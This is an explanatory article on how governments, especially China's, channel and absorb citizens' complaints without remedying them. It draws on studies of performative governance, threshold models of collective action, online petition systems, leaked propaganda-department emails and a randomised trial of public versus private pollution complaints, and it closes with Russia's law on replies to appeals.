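# AI systems that channel and absorb political dissent on behalf of those in power

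## What does it mean to absorb dissent, and why would a ruler do it?

Dissent is opposition to those in power or to their decisions, and it ranges from one person's complaint to an organised movement. Governments have long weakened it without silencing anybody, by opening petition offices and hotlines, appointing advisory boards and holding consultations. Officials sometimes grant what people ask for, and sometimes answer politely while the decision stands and the people who made it stay in their posts. Political scientists have studied this mostly in non-democratic countries, as part of research on authoritarian resilience, or why such governments last. Governments and online platforms have begun to use AI systems for parts of this work. These systems sort complaints, rank posts, answer citizens' questions and summarise what the public thinks of a plan.

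When residents of a Chinese coastal city phoned or visited its environmental protection bureau to complain about a factory polluting their air, officials heard them out politely and in private, with tea for those who came in person, and the factory kept running. The political scientist Iza Ding watched this routine for five months from inside the bureau of the city, which Ding calls Lakeville, and described it in The China Project's *The performative state of China's environmental governance* (2022), the transcript of a podcast interview. The officials had postgraduate degrees and carried tablets that fed a central database, but they lacked the legal authority to close a factory or issue a large fine, which the municipal government and the levels above it kept for themselves. So they focused on being nice to people, and the rule was never to hang up and to keep talking until the caller was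 satisfied, even when the subject was the caller's marriage. An official who did not seem devoted enough could lose the job.

Ding calls this performative governance. In *DING, Iza. 2022. The Performative State*, a review of Ding's book, Arantes quotes the book's definition, in which the state deploys "visual, verbal, and gestural symbols of good governance" for an audience of citizens. Ding's earlier article, *Performative Governance* (2020), distinguishes this from actually giving citizens what they demand.

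Channelling means directing dissent into a particular outlet, such as a hotline, a form or a moderated forum. Redress means remedying the grievance, not just replying to it. Absorption is channelling that leaves the grievance unremedied and also makes it harder for the grievance to affect a decision or combine with other people's. An office that fixes the smell from a factory has not absorbed the neighbours' dissent, even if they never think of protesting again, because it has remedied their grievance. A useless office has not absorbed dissent either if people leave and start a petition together, because it has not made it harder for them to combine their grievances.

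None of this requires the usual tools of control. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) divides those tools into censorship and repression, which suppress information by making it harder or more dangerous to say or learn something, and propaganda, which adds to the supply of the ruler's preferred story. In the Lakeville routine, the complaint reaches the office it was addressed to, and nobody deletes it, punishes the caller or needs to persuade the caller that the air is clean. Talgatova warns that real tactics often fit more than one category, and absorption does rely partly on the other tools. For example, a private hotline matters more in a country like China, where censors remove posts that could help people organise.

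Absorbing dissent most closely resembles co-optation, which means bringing critics into an institution's procedures so that they threaten it less. Gerschewski (2013) argues in *The three pillars of stability* that every autocracy rests on co-optation, repression and legitimation. A complaint form is a very weak kind of co-optation, because it gives critics a reference number but no role in making decisions.

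### Three older accounts

The vocabulary comes largely from American research that was not about dictatorships. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. The agency needed the goodwill of powerful local farm interests and won it by letting them in. Selznick called this process co-optation, which he defined as taking outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its existence. An organisation can quietly share power with people strong enough to hurt it, or it can give ordinary citizens the public appearance and the chores of authority while keeping the power itself. The farm interests that the agency let in changed its policies on land and conservation, which showed that co-optation changes the institution as well as the critic,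 at least when the critic has some strength to begin with.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) turned a similar observation into a scale. It ranks eight kinds of participation in American urban programmes by how much power citizens had over the result. At the bottom are manipulation and therapy, in which officials treat the citizen's attitude as the problem. Next are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because citizens may hear and speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Only the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens some power over the decision. The Lakeville official who played therapist on the phone was doing something very close to Arnstein's second rung.

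Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why rulers would want to absorb dissent. People unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and managers can learn from either response that something has gone wrong. But Hirschman thought that managers want to be free to act as they wish in the short run, so they have an interest in turning voice from feedback into a way of blowing off steam. His example was the official doubter inside Lyndon Johnson's administration during the Vietnam War. Colleagues expected the doubter to object and heard the objection out, but they had discounted it in advance.

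### What a ruler gets out of complaints

A ruler without competitive elections or a free press has trouble learning which groups have become dangerously unhappy and what local officials are doing. *Regularizing Rioting* (Lorentzen 2013) starts from these two problems. Complaints help with both. Someone who reports unpaid wages or a stinking canal gives the ruler information that the local official had strong reason to withhold.

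The Chinese state collects such information on a large scale. Repnikova, in *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism*, cites estimates of more than two million public opinion analysts and over 800 businesses working on opinion monitoring in the country, and describes officials whose only job is to spot trends before they turn into what the authorities call public opinion incidents. This monitoring also lets the central government supervise its subordinates. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ranked official accounts on the microblogging site Weibo every week by how effectively they solved problems. But such supervision is only as good as what it measures. Ding mentions a Beijing rule under which two citizen complaints, usually about an official's attitude, could greatly reduce that official's year-end bonus. Such a rule gives officials a strong reason to be polite but no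 reason to take on the factory.

Lorentzen extends the argument about information from complaints to protest. Using a formal model and the Chinese case, Lorentzen argues that an authoritarian government may benefit from tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests over narrow economic matters, because they show it where discontent has built up. Outsiders, by contrast, tend to read a rise in protest as a sign that such a government is in trouble. Marching takes time and carries some risk, so a group that marches anyway has shown that it is serious. The model predicts the most protest where discontent is neither very low nor very high. Contented people have no reason to march, and where nearly everyone is furious, a small march is too likely to become a big one for the ruler to allow it. In a later article, *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), Lorentzen applies similar reasoning to the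 press. A regime can let journalists investigate low-level officials and adjust how much it permits as social tension changes.

Tolerating protest, as Lorentzen describes it, need not mean absorbing it. If workers march over back pay and then receive it, they have obtained redress, and the ruler has also gained. The ruler still controls the scope of the protest, which stays small and economic and does not extend to who governs.

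A government may also want to look responsive, whether or not it is. Looking responsive can briefly raise approval. Ding cites a study by Huseyin Zengin, which found that the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, improved his approval for about two months by weeping in public. Ding points out that a politician does not have to cry every day to get this benefit.

Chen's *Review essay* surveys how scholars of Chinese politics use the safety valve analogy. It defines a safety valve as informal, temporary measures that appease aggrieved citizens, as opposed to lasting institutional reform. In Chen's account, these measures help a regime last by relieving frustration, making people less inclined to protest in the street, and sometimes informing the government about problems or potential opponents. Chen adds that the measures can sometimes work even when people don't find them credible. The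 metaphor makes this surprising claim sound more natural than it is. Unlike steam released from a boiler, a grievance remains after a fruitless complaint, and the person now also resents how the complaint office handled it.

The last motive is to stop people from organising, and private complaints help with this in a way that no opinion survey could. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tries to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him once his French visa ran out. Kuran argues that people falsify their preferences. Everyone has a private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, and a public one, which they show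 to others. In choosing what to show, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. The rewards for siding with the opposition grow with its apparent size. So a government that most people privately hate can look secure until some small event makes the opposition seem a little bigger, which draws a few more people into the open and makes it seem bigger again.

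Kuran's theory shows what a ruler could gain from a complaint hotline, though Kuran was not writing about hotlines. Hidden opposition is dangerous to a ruler, who cannot see it, but it also protects the ruler because opponents do not know about one another. A private complaint channel lets the ruler see some of this opposition without revealing it to the neighbours. It shows only some because a person too frightened to speak to a neighbour is unlikely to confide in a government office that takes names. Such channels pick up anger at a factory or a village official far more readily than hatred of the regime.

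### The arithmetic of joining in

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out how people's willingness to act depends on how many others are acting. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others they would have to see join before joining too. Someone with a threshold of 50 waits for fifty others, while someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. The threshold sums up everything the person stands to gain or lose, so a timid radical and a bold moderate can have the same threshold.

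Put 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and in the end all 100 join. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the process settles where F(r) = r.

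Now suppose an office satisfies the person with threshold 1 before the riot starts, and that person goes home. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but the next person needs to see two others rioting and sees only one, so nobody else joins. In Granovetter's own version, a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, and the result is again one rioter, with 99 onlookers. A newspaper would report the full riot as the work of a radical crowd and the broken window as the work of one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost the same people.

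A single missing link is a weak basis for a theory of government, so the next example uses a crowd with 20 people at each of the thresholds 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. If no one intervenes, all 100 act. The table shows what happens when an office first satisfies ten or eleven of the people with threshold 0.

| Round | People acting, ten satisfied | People acting, eleven satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
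| 2 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 70 | 9 |
| 4 | 90 | 9 |

If ten people are satisfied, the ten who remain at threshold 0 are just enough to bring in everyone at threshold 10. That makes 30 people, which is enough to bring in those at thresholds 20 and 30, and the resulting 70 bring in the rest. If eleven are satisfied, only nine people act, one too few to bring in anyone else. Remedying the eleventh person's grievance therefore keeps home 80 people whose own grievances have not been addressed.

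The effect depends heavily on who gets the remedies. If the same eleven remedies go to people with threshold 40, 89 people still act. A ruler cannot observe thresholds, but the people who complain first and loudest are plausibly the ones who would act first, so an office that simply responds to them may reach the right people without any theory. The same result is possible without remedies. If a friendly official persuades eleven of the right people to wait for the outcome of an inquiry, only nine people act for as long as the eleven keep waiting.

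The same sensitivity can hurt the ruler. Granovetter also tried thresholds spread in a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. People in the square would not notice the slight change in thresholds that caused the jump.

The account so far assumes that everyone in the square can see everyone else. Granovetter notes that this is often unrealistic, and that people respond to the turnout they perceive. In one of his examples, a person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined, which is too few for the person to join. But suppose the person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. The perceived share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins.

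Private complaints hide how many people are angry. Suppose 100 neighbours of the factory would each join a public campaign after learning that enough others were angry too, with thresholds running from 0 others to 99. If they all complain publicly, everyone can see that the other 99 are angry, and every threshold is met. If they all telephone an office instead, each knows only of their own complaint. Only the person with threshold 0 starts a campaign, and the person with threshold 1 joins only if that campaign is visible. Only the office knows how many people complained, and it has not satisfied any of them.

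Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who lived under communist rule in Poland, doubts that the size of the opposition matters this much. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), he objects that threshold models of revolution assume people can infer something about the opposition's chance of winning from its size. In communist Poland most people opposed the regime and it made no difference, because everyone believed that the Soviet Army would not let communism fall. Numbers began to matter only once it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not step in. This is a good objection to threshold models, but it has less force in a local dispute, where the neighbours of a factory are not facing the Soviet Army and a few hundred signatures might well sway a mayor. Przeworski also notes that only about one authoritarian breakdown in eight results from mass protest from below,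 so fear of the crowd probably doesn't explain everything an autocrat does.

### Could anything count against the idea?

A theory of absorption can't be tested if its defenders interpret every outcome as support for it. They can call it co-optation when the state answers a complaint and repression when the state ignores one. If people then stay at home, defenders can say the system worked, and if people protest, defenders can say the protest let them vent their anger.

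Leiden University's *Authoritarian Teleology* (2025), the abstract of a lecture by Ding, criticises a functionalist tendency in explanations of why authoritarian regimes endure, the habit of explaining whatever a regime does by how it benefits the regime. Przeworski makes the same point by noting that autocracies also collect garbage, regulate traffic and issue dog licences. All of these activities have some effect on stability, but stability is not necessarily the reason for them. A regime may, for example, run a pothole hotline because it wants potholes fixed.

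If responsiveness to citizens keeps the Chinese regime stable, a long decline in responsiveness should eventually make the regime less stable. *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* (2019), a review of research on how Chinese officials respond to citizens, finds early signs that the government became less responsive under Xi Jinping, along with forces pushing the other way. It calls for studies that follow responsiveness over time, which could help test this claim.

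A lack of protest does not show that a ruler has absorbed dissent. Przeworski argues that where people are unable to object, an observer can learn nothing from the absence of protest, because contentment and fear look the same from outside. Chance can also prevent a riot. Granovetter imagined a city where a perfectly representative crowd of 100 would riot, given each person's threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. He then drew crowds from the city at random. In about half of them, nobody riots or only one person does, because the crowd happens to lack someone with threshold 0 or threshold 1. If a town has a complaint hotline and no riots, the hotline may have calmed people, or the town may have been lucky.

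It is better, then, to examine the channel than the street. Four questions do most of the work, and an outsider can check each of them without knowing what anybody intended:

1. Was the grievance remedied?
2. Could the complainants see one another, or at least see how many they were?
3. Could the process have changed the decision?
4. Did other routes stay open, such as the press, the courts, an election or a march?

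A channel is absorbing dissent if the answer to all four questions is no, and is doing what complaint channels are for if all four answers are yes. Most channels will have a mix of answers, which is more informative than a single verdict.

In the Lakeville routine, the answers to the first three questions are mostly no. The smell remained, the calls were private, and the bureau lacked the authority to close the plant however strong the case. The answer to the fourth is less clear. Chinese social media was full of complaints about air pollution during those years, and the journalist Chai Jing's 2015 documentary *Under the Dome* drew a huge audience. Lakeville's callers could therefore express their anger publicly elsewhere, at least for a while, and the bureau absorbed only part of it.

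The second question matters for more than organising. *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* (2022) describes a randomised trial that Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and their co-authors ran in China. Volunteers tracked the emissions of more than 25,000 industrial firms every day. The team randomly assigned each firm to receive a public complaint, a private complaint or none on the day after it broke its limit. Public appeals were posted on Weibo. The team's underlying paper, *The Squeaky Wheel Gets More Grease*, defines a private appeal as one that other members of the public could not observe.

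Firms that drew public complaints cut their violations by more than 60 per cent. Private complaints helped too, but less. When the researchers added likes and shares to a public post, so that it seemed to have growing support, regulators were 40 per cent more likely to reply and 65 per cent more likely to inspect the plant. A private channel doesn't necessarily absorb dissent, since some of the private complaints led to cleaner factories. But keeping complaints out of view made them less effective, even when the complainants had no thought of organising, because officials work harder when people are watching. The volunteers also had a daily record of which firm had exceeded which limit. Most residents lack such a record, so their case is weaker when they ring up to report a bad smell.

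The fourth question helps explain why the same gesture can succeed in one country and fail in another. After water pollution crises in both China and Vietnam, officials swam in the river for the cameras. Ding found that the swim was better received in China, and attributes the difference to the fact that Vietnam did not censor Facebook and Google. Vietnamese citizens could read about official malpractice in the same feed that showed them the swimmers.

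Democracies deliberately channel conflict too. Courts, ombudsmen and planning hearings exist partly so that people will not settle disputes in the street. New Books Network's *The Performative State*, a summary of Ding's book, says that both democratic and authoritarian states engage in performative governance. One of Ding's cases is Flint, Michigan, where officials took no action over the water supply for a long time, until a whistleblower went to the press and Virginia Tech researchers published a report. Politicians then drank the water on television, but Ding says the gesture did not work.

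The four questions apply unchanged to a democracy. Suppose a resident takes the factory to court and loses. The grievance remains, so the answer to the first question is no. But losing in a fair process is not absorption. The hearing was public, the judge could have stopped the factory, and the resident can still campaign, talk to reporters and vote against the mayor. A town that opens a consultation after signing the contract does worse on the four questions, even if it holds elections, because the answer to the third was already no before the first comment came in.

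None of the questions is about motive, and Lakeville shows why it is better to leave motive out. The China Project pressed Ding on whether the tea could keep working on people whose air stayed dirty. Ding answered that the officials were not thinking that far ahead and had no Machiavellian scheme to raise support for the regime in six months or a year. They were getting through the day's crises and protecting their jobs and bonuses. Their superiors may have taken a longer view, but officials could respond kindly to complaints and leave them unresolved without taking one themselves, because their office was responsible for the air and had no authority over the factory. An office with the power to close the factory could have acted on the same complaints. China's environmental bureaus have gained authority since then, especially after a reorganisation of ministries in 2018, and Ding sees them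 moving, unevenly, towards fixing the things people complain about.

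## What happens to a complaint in a state-run online system?

In F District, part of one of China's largest cities, residents can scan a QR code and send the government a complaint as a text, voice message or photograph. The district's petition office copied the idea from food delivery. Residents place an "order", the office passes it to the department or village responsible, and officials have seven days to reply. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studies this service and the district's complaints website. Both are managed complaint systems, official channels where the state decides what people may submit, who sees it and what counts as handled.

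People in China have long petitioned the government by taking grievances to its offices in person or by letter. The central government asked for an online version in 2014, and national rules on how to run it took effect in May 2022. Hu and colleagues studied the system in F District, which has about 1.12 million people and many disputes over construction and property management. They sorted 861 cases from the district's website by what officials did about each one. They also interviewed 28 petition officials, 22 petitioners and 14 judicial staff and academics, and obtained internal documents on how the government grades the officials who handle complaints.

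### From submission to reply

On the website, a resident registers, picks a category, describes the problem, states a demand and attaches evidence. Officials are more likely to accept a complaint made under a real name. In the delivery-style app, software classifies the dispute and forwards it. Some hotlines now use language models for this. Noise and quarrels between neighbours go to village legal advisers and volunteers. Fights, injuries and property damage go to a network of police, law firms, courts and the local judicial office, which tries to mediate before anyone sues. The same network handles severe conflicts, which include collective, urgent and intractable disputes, so a grievance that many people share is treated differently from the start.

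Petition officials then check that the demand is legal and reasonable, and refer it to the department that could meet it. The petition office cannot order the water bureau to clean a river or the transport department to add a bus stop. One official told the researchers that the office can only ask other departments to cooperate, though its staff take the blame if the case goes badly.

Officials face discipline if they do not answer a complaint within seven days, but the rule does not govern what the answer contains. A week was long enough for the water bureau to clear rubbish from a riverbank for one petitioner, but it is far too short to settle a demolition dispute or arrange a lift for an old block of flats. Another official said of such cases, "Even artificial intelligence cannot solve them!"

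Officials resolved the problem in 31.2 per cent of the 861 cases. In another 37.8 per cent they took some action, such as an inspection, without necessarily resolving the problem. In the remaining 31.0 per cent they only replied. Any citizen can score the handling of a case from 0 to 100, and the average score is the public satisfaction rate. This rate was 92.1 per cent for resolved cases, 62.3 per cent where officials took some action and 31.3 per cent where they only replied.

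A resident who asked how to get health insurance for a newborn received full instructions. A Mr Ruan complained about cracked walls and a leak in his house after a nearby factory building was relocated. His house was inspected, but officials then declared the complaint inadmissible and suggested a lawsuit, although courts may refuse such cases and plaintiffs seldom win them. People who wanted more bus stops and underground stations were told that the government would treat their petition "as a reference for our work". Other residents wanted the government to dismantle chemical plants whose toxic gases were harming their health. Officials instead replied that a peasant housing project was on hold, encouraged villagers to renovate their homes and thanked everyone for their support.

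Results varied widely with the kind of case.

| Kind of case | Cases | Resolved | Answered without action | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about policy and procedure | 116 | 86.2% | 5.1% | 77.1% |
| Environment | 256 | 32.4% | 21.4% | 60.9% |
| Infrastructure | 111 | 29.7% | 35.1% | 56.7% |
| Education | 49 | 18.3% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Rights and interests | 169 | 17.1% | 41.4% | 51.4% |
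| Transport | 116 | 10.3% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Other, mainly policy suggestions | 44 | 6.8% | 43.1% | 51.2% |

The questions in the first row raise the overall resolution rate a lot. Someone who asks how to insure a baby usually has no grievance, and a correct answer resolves the case. Officials resolved 169 of the other 745 cases, or 23 per cent.

Meanwhile, the annual completion rate was 91 per cent. A petition official surnamed Zhang explained the difference to the researchers. Completion usually means that the office has followed the procedure and told petitioners the outcome, while resolution means that they got what they asked for. If a demand has no basis in law or policy, or there is no money to meet it, officials still reply, but "we can only do it perfunctorily". The case can then count as complete even though nothing will be done about the complaint.

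The two rates need careful interpretation. All 861 published cases received an answer, so the 91 per cent figure evidently describes a wider set of complaints. Some of the cases in which officials took action may also have been resolved later, so the true resolution rate for published cases could be anywhere between 31 and 69 per cent. Some complaints, such as a request for an underground station near home, do not necessarily involve a wrong. The satisfaction rates are less reliable still, because only 409 of the cases had a score.

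A bigger problem is that officials chose which cases to publish. The national petition bureau required them to put at least 30 per cent of each year's cases online. They could not edit a complaint, since the website carries a scan of the original letter, but they could leave it out. One official said they had to consider whether a case would anger the public or lead other petitioners to cause trouble. They therefore withheld cases that were sensitive, personal or close to collective action. Disputes over relocation or unfinished homes rarely appear on the site. Buyers in an abandoned housing project share the same grievance, and a public post would let them learn about each other.

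These disputes are also among the hardest to settle, so the resolution rate is probably lower for all complaints than for the published ones. In 2024, officials no longer had to publish cases as a condition of their assessment, and the number of posts fell sharply.

### Working for the people above

Hu and colleagues call this pattern mechanical responsiveness. Officials use digital procedures to give the impression, mainly to their superiors, that they are handling complaints well and preventing unrest. The F District official, for example, has to answer on time. In Iza Ding's account of performative governance, officials perform for citizens instead, as when the Lakeville official had to be kind to the caller.

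The grading criteria explain much of this. They mostly measure speed and volume, such as how promptly officials handle petitions, how many they answer and how many people complain again, though they also include public satisfaction. An official who causes a major collective incident by mishandling a case fails the assessment outright.

Officials' fear of such incidents can help complainants. In June 2023 more than 30 migrant workers went to a local judicial office in F District over unpaid wages. Officials found that the owner of the construction site owed money to more than 130 workers, and classed the case as a serious collective conflict. The police ordered the owner to pay, and the petition office, hoping to avoid a mass petition, persuaded the workers' leaders to accept mediation by video. By early July the owner had agreed to pay everyone within ten days. The official system apparently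 helped the workers because there were so many of them.

The official who dealt with them, a Ms Fang at the petition office, did less well. One worker demanded payment within five days, insulted her and reported her to the disciplinary commission for inaction. Her superiors called her in, and the head of the office then kept citing the case as a warning to other staff. Ms Fang concluded that officials "should be cold and neutral" towards petitioners. A colleague with seven years in the office said everyone there wanted to leave, because nobody valued their achievements and any mistake brought severe punishment.

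The office's leaders fared better. State media praised the delivery service, and in early 2024 its leaders received posts in the Discipline Inspection Commission, which Hu and colleagues count as a promotion. But although the office was answering more people, a growing number of residents had been bypassing the district and taking their complaints to higher levels of government since the service began.

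### Who gets an answer?

F District is a single, much-publicised case, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. National studies have mostly measured whether officials reply, which is a simpler question.

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. It came from an invented man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was sick and his son was at school. His residential committee had told him that he was not eligible for Dibao, China's minimum income benefit, and he asked the county to help him get it. The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The control version contained only this request. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that they would work out what they could do together. In the third, he threatened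 to report the matter to higher officials, and in the fourth, he mentioned that he was a long-standing and loyal member of the Communist Party.

The plain plea drew a reply from 32 per cent of counties. Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by about 10 percentage points, and threatening to tell superiors raised it by about 8. The difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance. Expressing party loyalty raised the rate by 4 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

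The hint of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly, by about 10 percentage points from a base of 21 per cent. A public reply also displays the threat, but officials may have wanted other people in the same position to see that the county was dealing with the matter. They could usually have kept the post hidden, because fewer than 5 per cent of the forums displayed new posts before someone had reviewed them.

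Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, tested the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online channel for contacting China's prefecture-level governments, the tier above the counties. Nearly all 336 of these governments had one by 2014. In 2012 and 2013 they sent 1,225 requests in the names of invented jobseekers, migrant workers, entrepreneurs and graduates, asking about matters such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business taxes. Mayors' offices gave helpful answers to 43 per cent, a better record than several earlier studies had found for the offices of elected representatives in democracies. Offices in places with more industry and services, and in places with more social unrest, answered better. The usual measures of state capacity and economic development did not predict good service.

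Distelhorst and Hou argue that this happens because the government needs the information in the letters, and people will stop writing if nobody answers. The government therefore has to provide a reasonable service, even to people who pose no threat.

Both experiments measured the easiest part of officials' job. Distelhorst and Hou asked for information they expected officials to have readily available, the kind of request F District resolved 86 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues asked for help with a benefit, but they counted any reply a person had written, including a request for more details. Neither team could find out whether a family would have received the money, because the requests were invented.

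Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How institutionalized feedback works*, collected 238,835 messages that people posted on the Local Leader Message Board in 2020 and 2021. The board is a national website where citizens write to the Party secretary of their city or prefecture, and anyone can read the replies. Officials answered 97.6 per cent of the messages, usually within a few weeks. Of the replies, 70.8 per cent contained something concrete, 46.1 per cent described an action and 15.0 per cent indicated that officials had resolved the problem.

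The gap between 97.6 and 15.0 per cent looks much like the one between completion and resolution in F District. But it is based on the wording of officials' replies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a written promise does not always lead to action. Some problems may also have been solved after the reply was sent.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether complaints get better treatment than the questions, suggestions, thank-you notes and requests for help that people also post. After adjusting for features of the message, the reply, the local leader and the city, they found that the odds of a concrete reply were about 40 per cent higher for a complaint. They conclude that officials take complaints seriously even when these pose no direct threat to stability. Messages containing words associated with protest also got better replies, but the difference in odds was only 6 to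 8 per cent, and complaints kept their advantage when the analysis adjusted for those words. The word list is a loose measure of threat, however, since 41 per cent of all messages contained at least one of its terms.

Why complaints do better is still mostly unexplained. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the government's wish to hear bad news and officials' wish to avoid blame. But in their statistical tests, the negative tone of complaints accounts for about 7 per cent of the advantage, and each of two measures of risk accounts for between 1 and 3 per cent.

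The findings of the county experiment and the message board study are compatible. A hint of organising makes a reply more likely, but officials also reply to many people who give no such hint. Fear of unrest may influence those replies too, because an official who can lose their career over a single collective incident has a reason to answer before anyone makes a threat.

### What superiors do not hear

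A central government can use complaints to supervise local officials only if the complaints reach it. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) checked whether they do, using a rare source, emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture they call J. Prefecture. Part of the department's job was to search the internet for posts that were causing public anger and compile them into reports. The complaints were online posts, many of them on sites outside the prefecture's control, rather than petitions filed with an office. Some reports went to the provincial authorities and others stayed inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what the department knew with what it passed on.

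Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 separate items and sent 590, or 42 per cent, to the province. It sent 17 of the 78 items that accused the prefecture's own government of wrongdoing, or 22 per cent. It also sent half of the accusations against county governments without close ties to the prefecture's leaders, and 38 per cent of those against governments of counties where at least two of the leaders had been born or had worked.

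One complaint that stayed in the prefecture alleged that about ten city management officers had beaten people for amusement outside a building where a conference on petitions and social stability was being held.

The department also tended to hold back grievances that affected more than one person or household. Pan and Chen found that these were 46 percentage points less likely to be passed up than individual ones, which is striking because higher officials worry so much about unrest. The estimate relies on a small number of individual complaints, since 95 per cent of the complaints concerned groups. Posts about past protests or other collective action were no less likely to be passed up, perhaps because the province could hear about those events from the police.

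The prefecture's leaders controlled the career of the propaganda chief who was supposed to monitor them. The chief's department could meet its duty to report without falsifying anything, by sending the province genuine complaints about taxis and student safety and leaving out the dangerous ones. This was less risky than inventing figures. The prefecture censored accusations on websites it managed, but most remained visible elsewhere, and the province could have found them if it had made the effort.

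The evidence consists of emails from one prefecture and doesn't cover phone calls or meetings, so the province may have learned some of this in other ways. Pan and Chen note that by December 2016, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of J. Prefecture's prefecture-level officials, including those whom citizens had accused. Either successful concealment or false accusations could explain this.

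The leaked emails help explain why mechanical responsiveness can last. Superiors can easily check whether a reply went out within seven days, but they have a much harder time learning that the reply was worthless or that the complaint was about the person reporting to them.

### Complaints that brought a remedy

The Local Leader Message Board avoids part of this problem because its replies are public and local governments have limited influence over it. Wang and colleagues compared it with Wuhan's own message site, using 157,221 posts from 2019. On the Wuhan site, complaints received slightly more concrete replies than other messages but were no more likely to be resolved. On the national board, complaints did better on both measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that local officials take a site more seriously when the central authorities run it, and that Wuhan's lower-level offices may have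 lacked the resources or authority to solve the harder problems.

Messages on such boards may also change policy. Wang and colleagues cite several studies, including Jiang, Meng and Zhang's *From Internet to Social Safety Net* (2019), as evidence that attention to online complaints brings government policy closer to what the public wants. This would be more valuable redress than an individual reply, since a change in welfare policy can help people who never complained. But Wang and colleagues also warn that a government that relies too heavily on managing complaints may put off substantial reform.

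The strongest evidence that complaints can bring a remedy comes from the randomised trial in which volunteers reported polluting firms either publicly on Weibo or privately. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results. The trial ran from May to December 2020 and covered plants that produced more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Volunteers complained privately to regulators through a hotline, a government website or a direct message, or to the firm by telephone. The public complaints used wording as close as possible to that of the private ones, so the main difference was who could see them.

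On an average day, 0.94 per cent of the firms that drew no complaints broke an emission limit. Private complaints reduced the rate of violations by about 24 per cent, and public complaints by about 62 per cent. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' emissions by 12.2 per cent and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 per cent. The effects of private complaints on both pollutants were much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

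A little publicity was enough to make regulators reply and inspect more often, and their replies became twice as long. A typical post attracted fewer than one like or share, and the researchers paid a company to add only about ten. Regulators had told the team beforehand that they watched social media to settle problems before anger spread, and that several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs because of unrest over pollution. The 2024 published version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests in its abstract that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from promoting economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution.

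Private complaints therefore reduced violations only about two fifths as much as public posts did. Officials in F District withhold grievances from their website when many people share them. If publicity works for housing disputes as it did for factories, those complainants lose their best way of getting officials to act, as well as the chance to find one another.

Buntaine and colleagues found no sign that violations moved to other firms, though officials might have dealt with the firms that drew complaints by neglecting the rest. They tested for this by assigning 95 per cent of firms to the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was 3.5 per cent lower in the cities with more complaints, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

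Complaints about pollution from large factories are unusually easy to resolve. The government already published hourly emissions data, the limits were explicit, and inspectors could impose penalties. Most large plants that the researchers visited already owned the equipment to meet the limits and sometimes switched it off to save money, so a regulator could often fix the problem by making a firm turn it back on. Almost all of the improvement came from firms that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the trial. Officials have no similarly simple remedy for a family whose home has been demolished.

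### Russia's right to a reply

Russia gives complainants a legal right to an answer. Under Federal Law 59-FZ of 2006, an agency must register a written appeal within three days, forward it within seven if it belongs elsewhere, and answer it within 30, which can be extended by another 30. The law forbids officials to forward a complaint to the person or body it is about. This rule addresses the kind of conflict of interest seen in J. Prefecture, where a department decided whether to report on its own bosses. The law also requires officials to take steps to restore violated rights. But the 30-day deadline, like F District's seven-day one, requires only a reply, so an agency can meet it by explaining why it will do nothing.

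Russians can also bring an appeal to the president's reception offices in Moscow and the regions. Staff commonly refer it to the agency with authority over the matter. As in F District, the office that receives the complaint often cannot resolve it, although a request from the president's staff presumably carries more weight than one from a district petition office.

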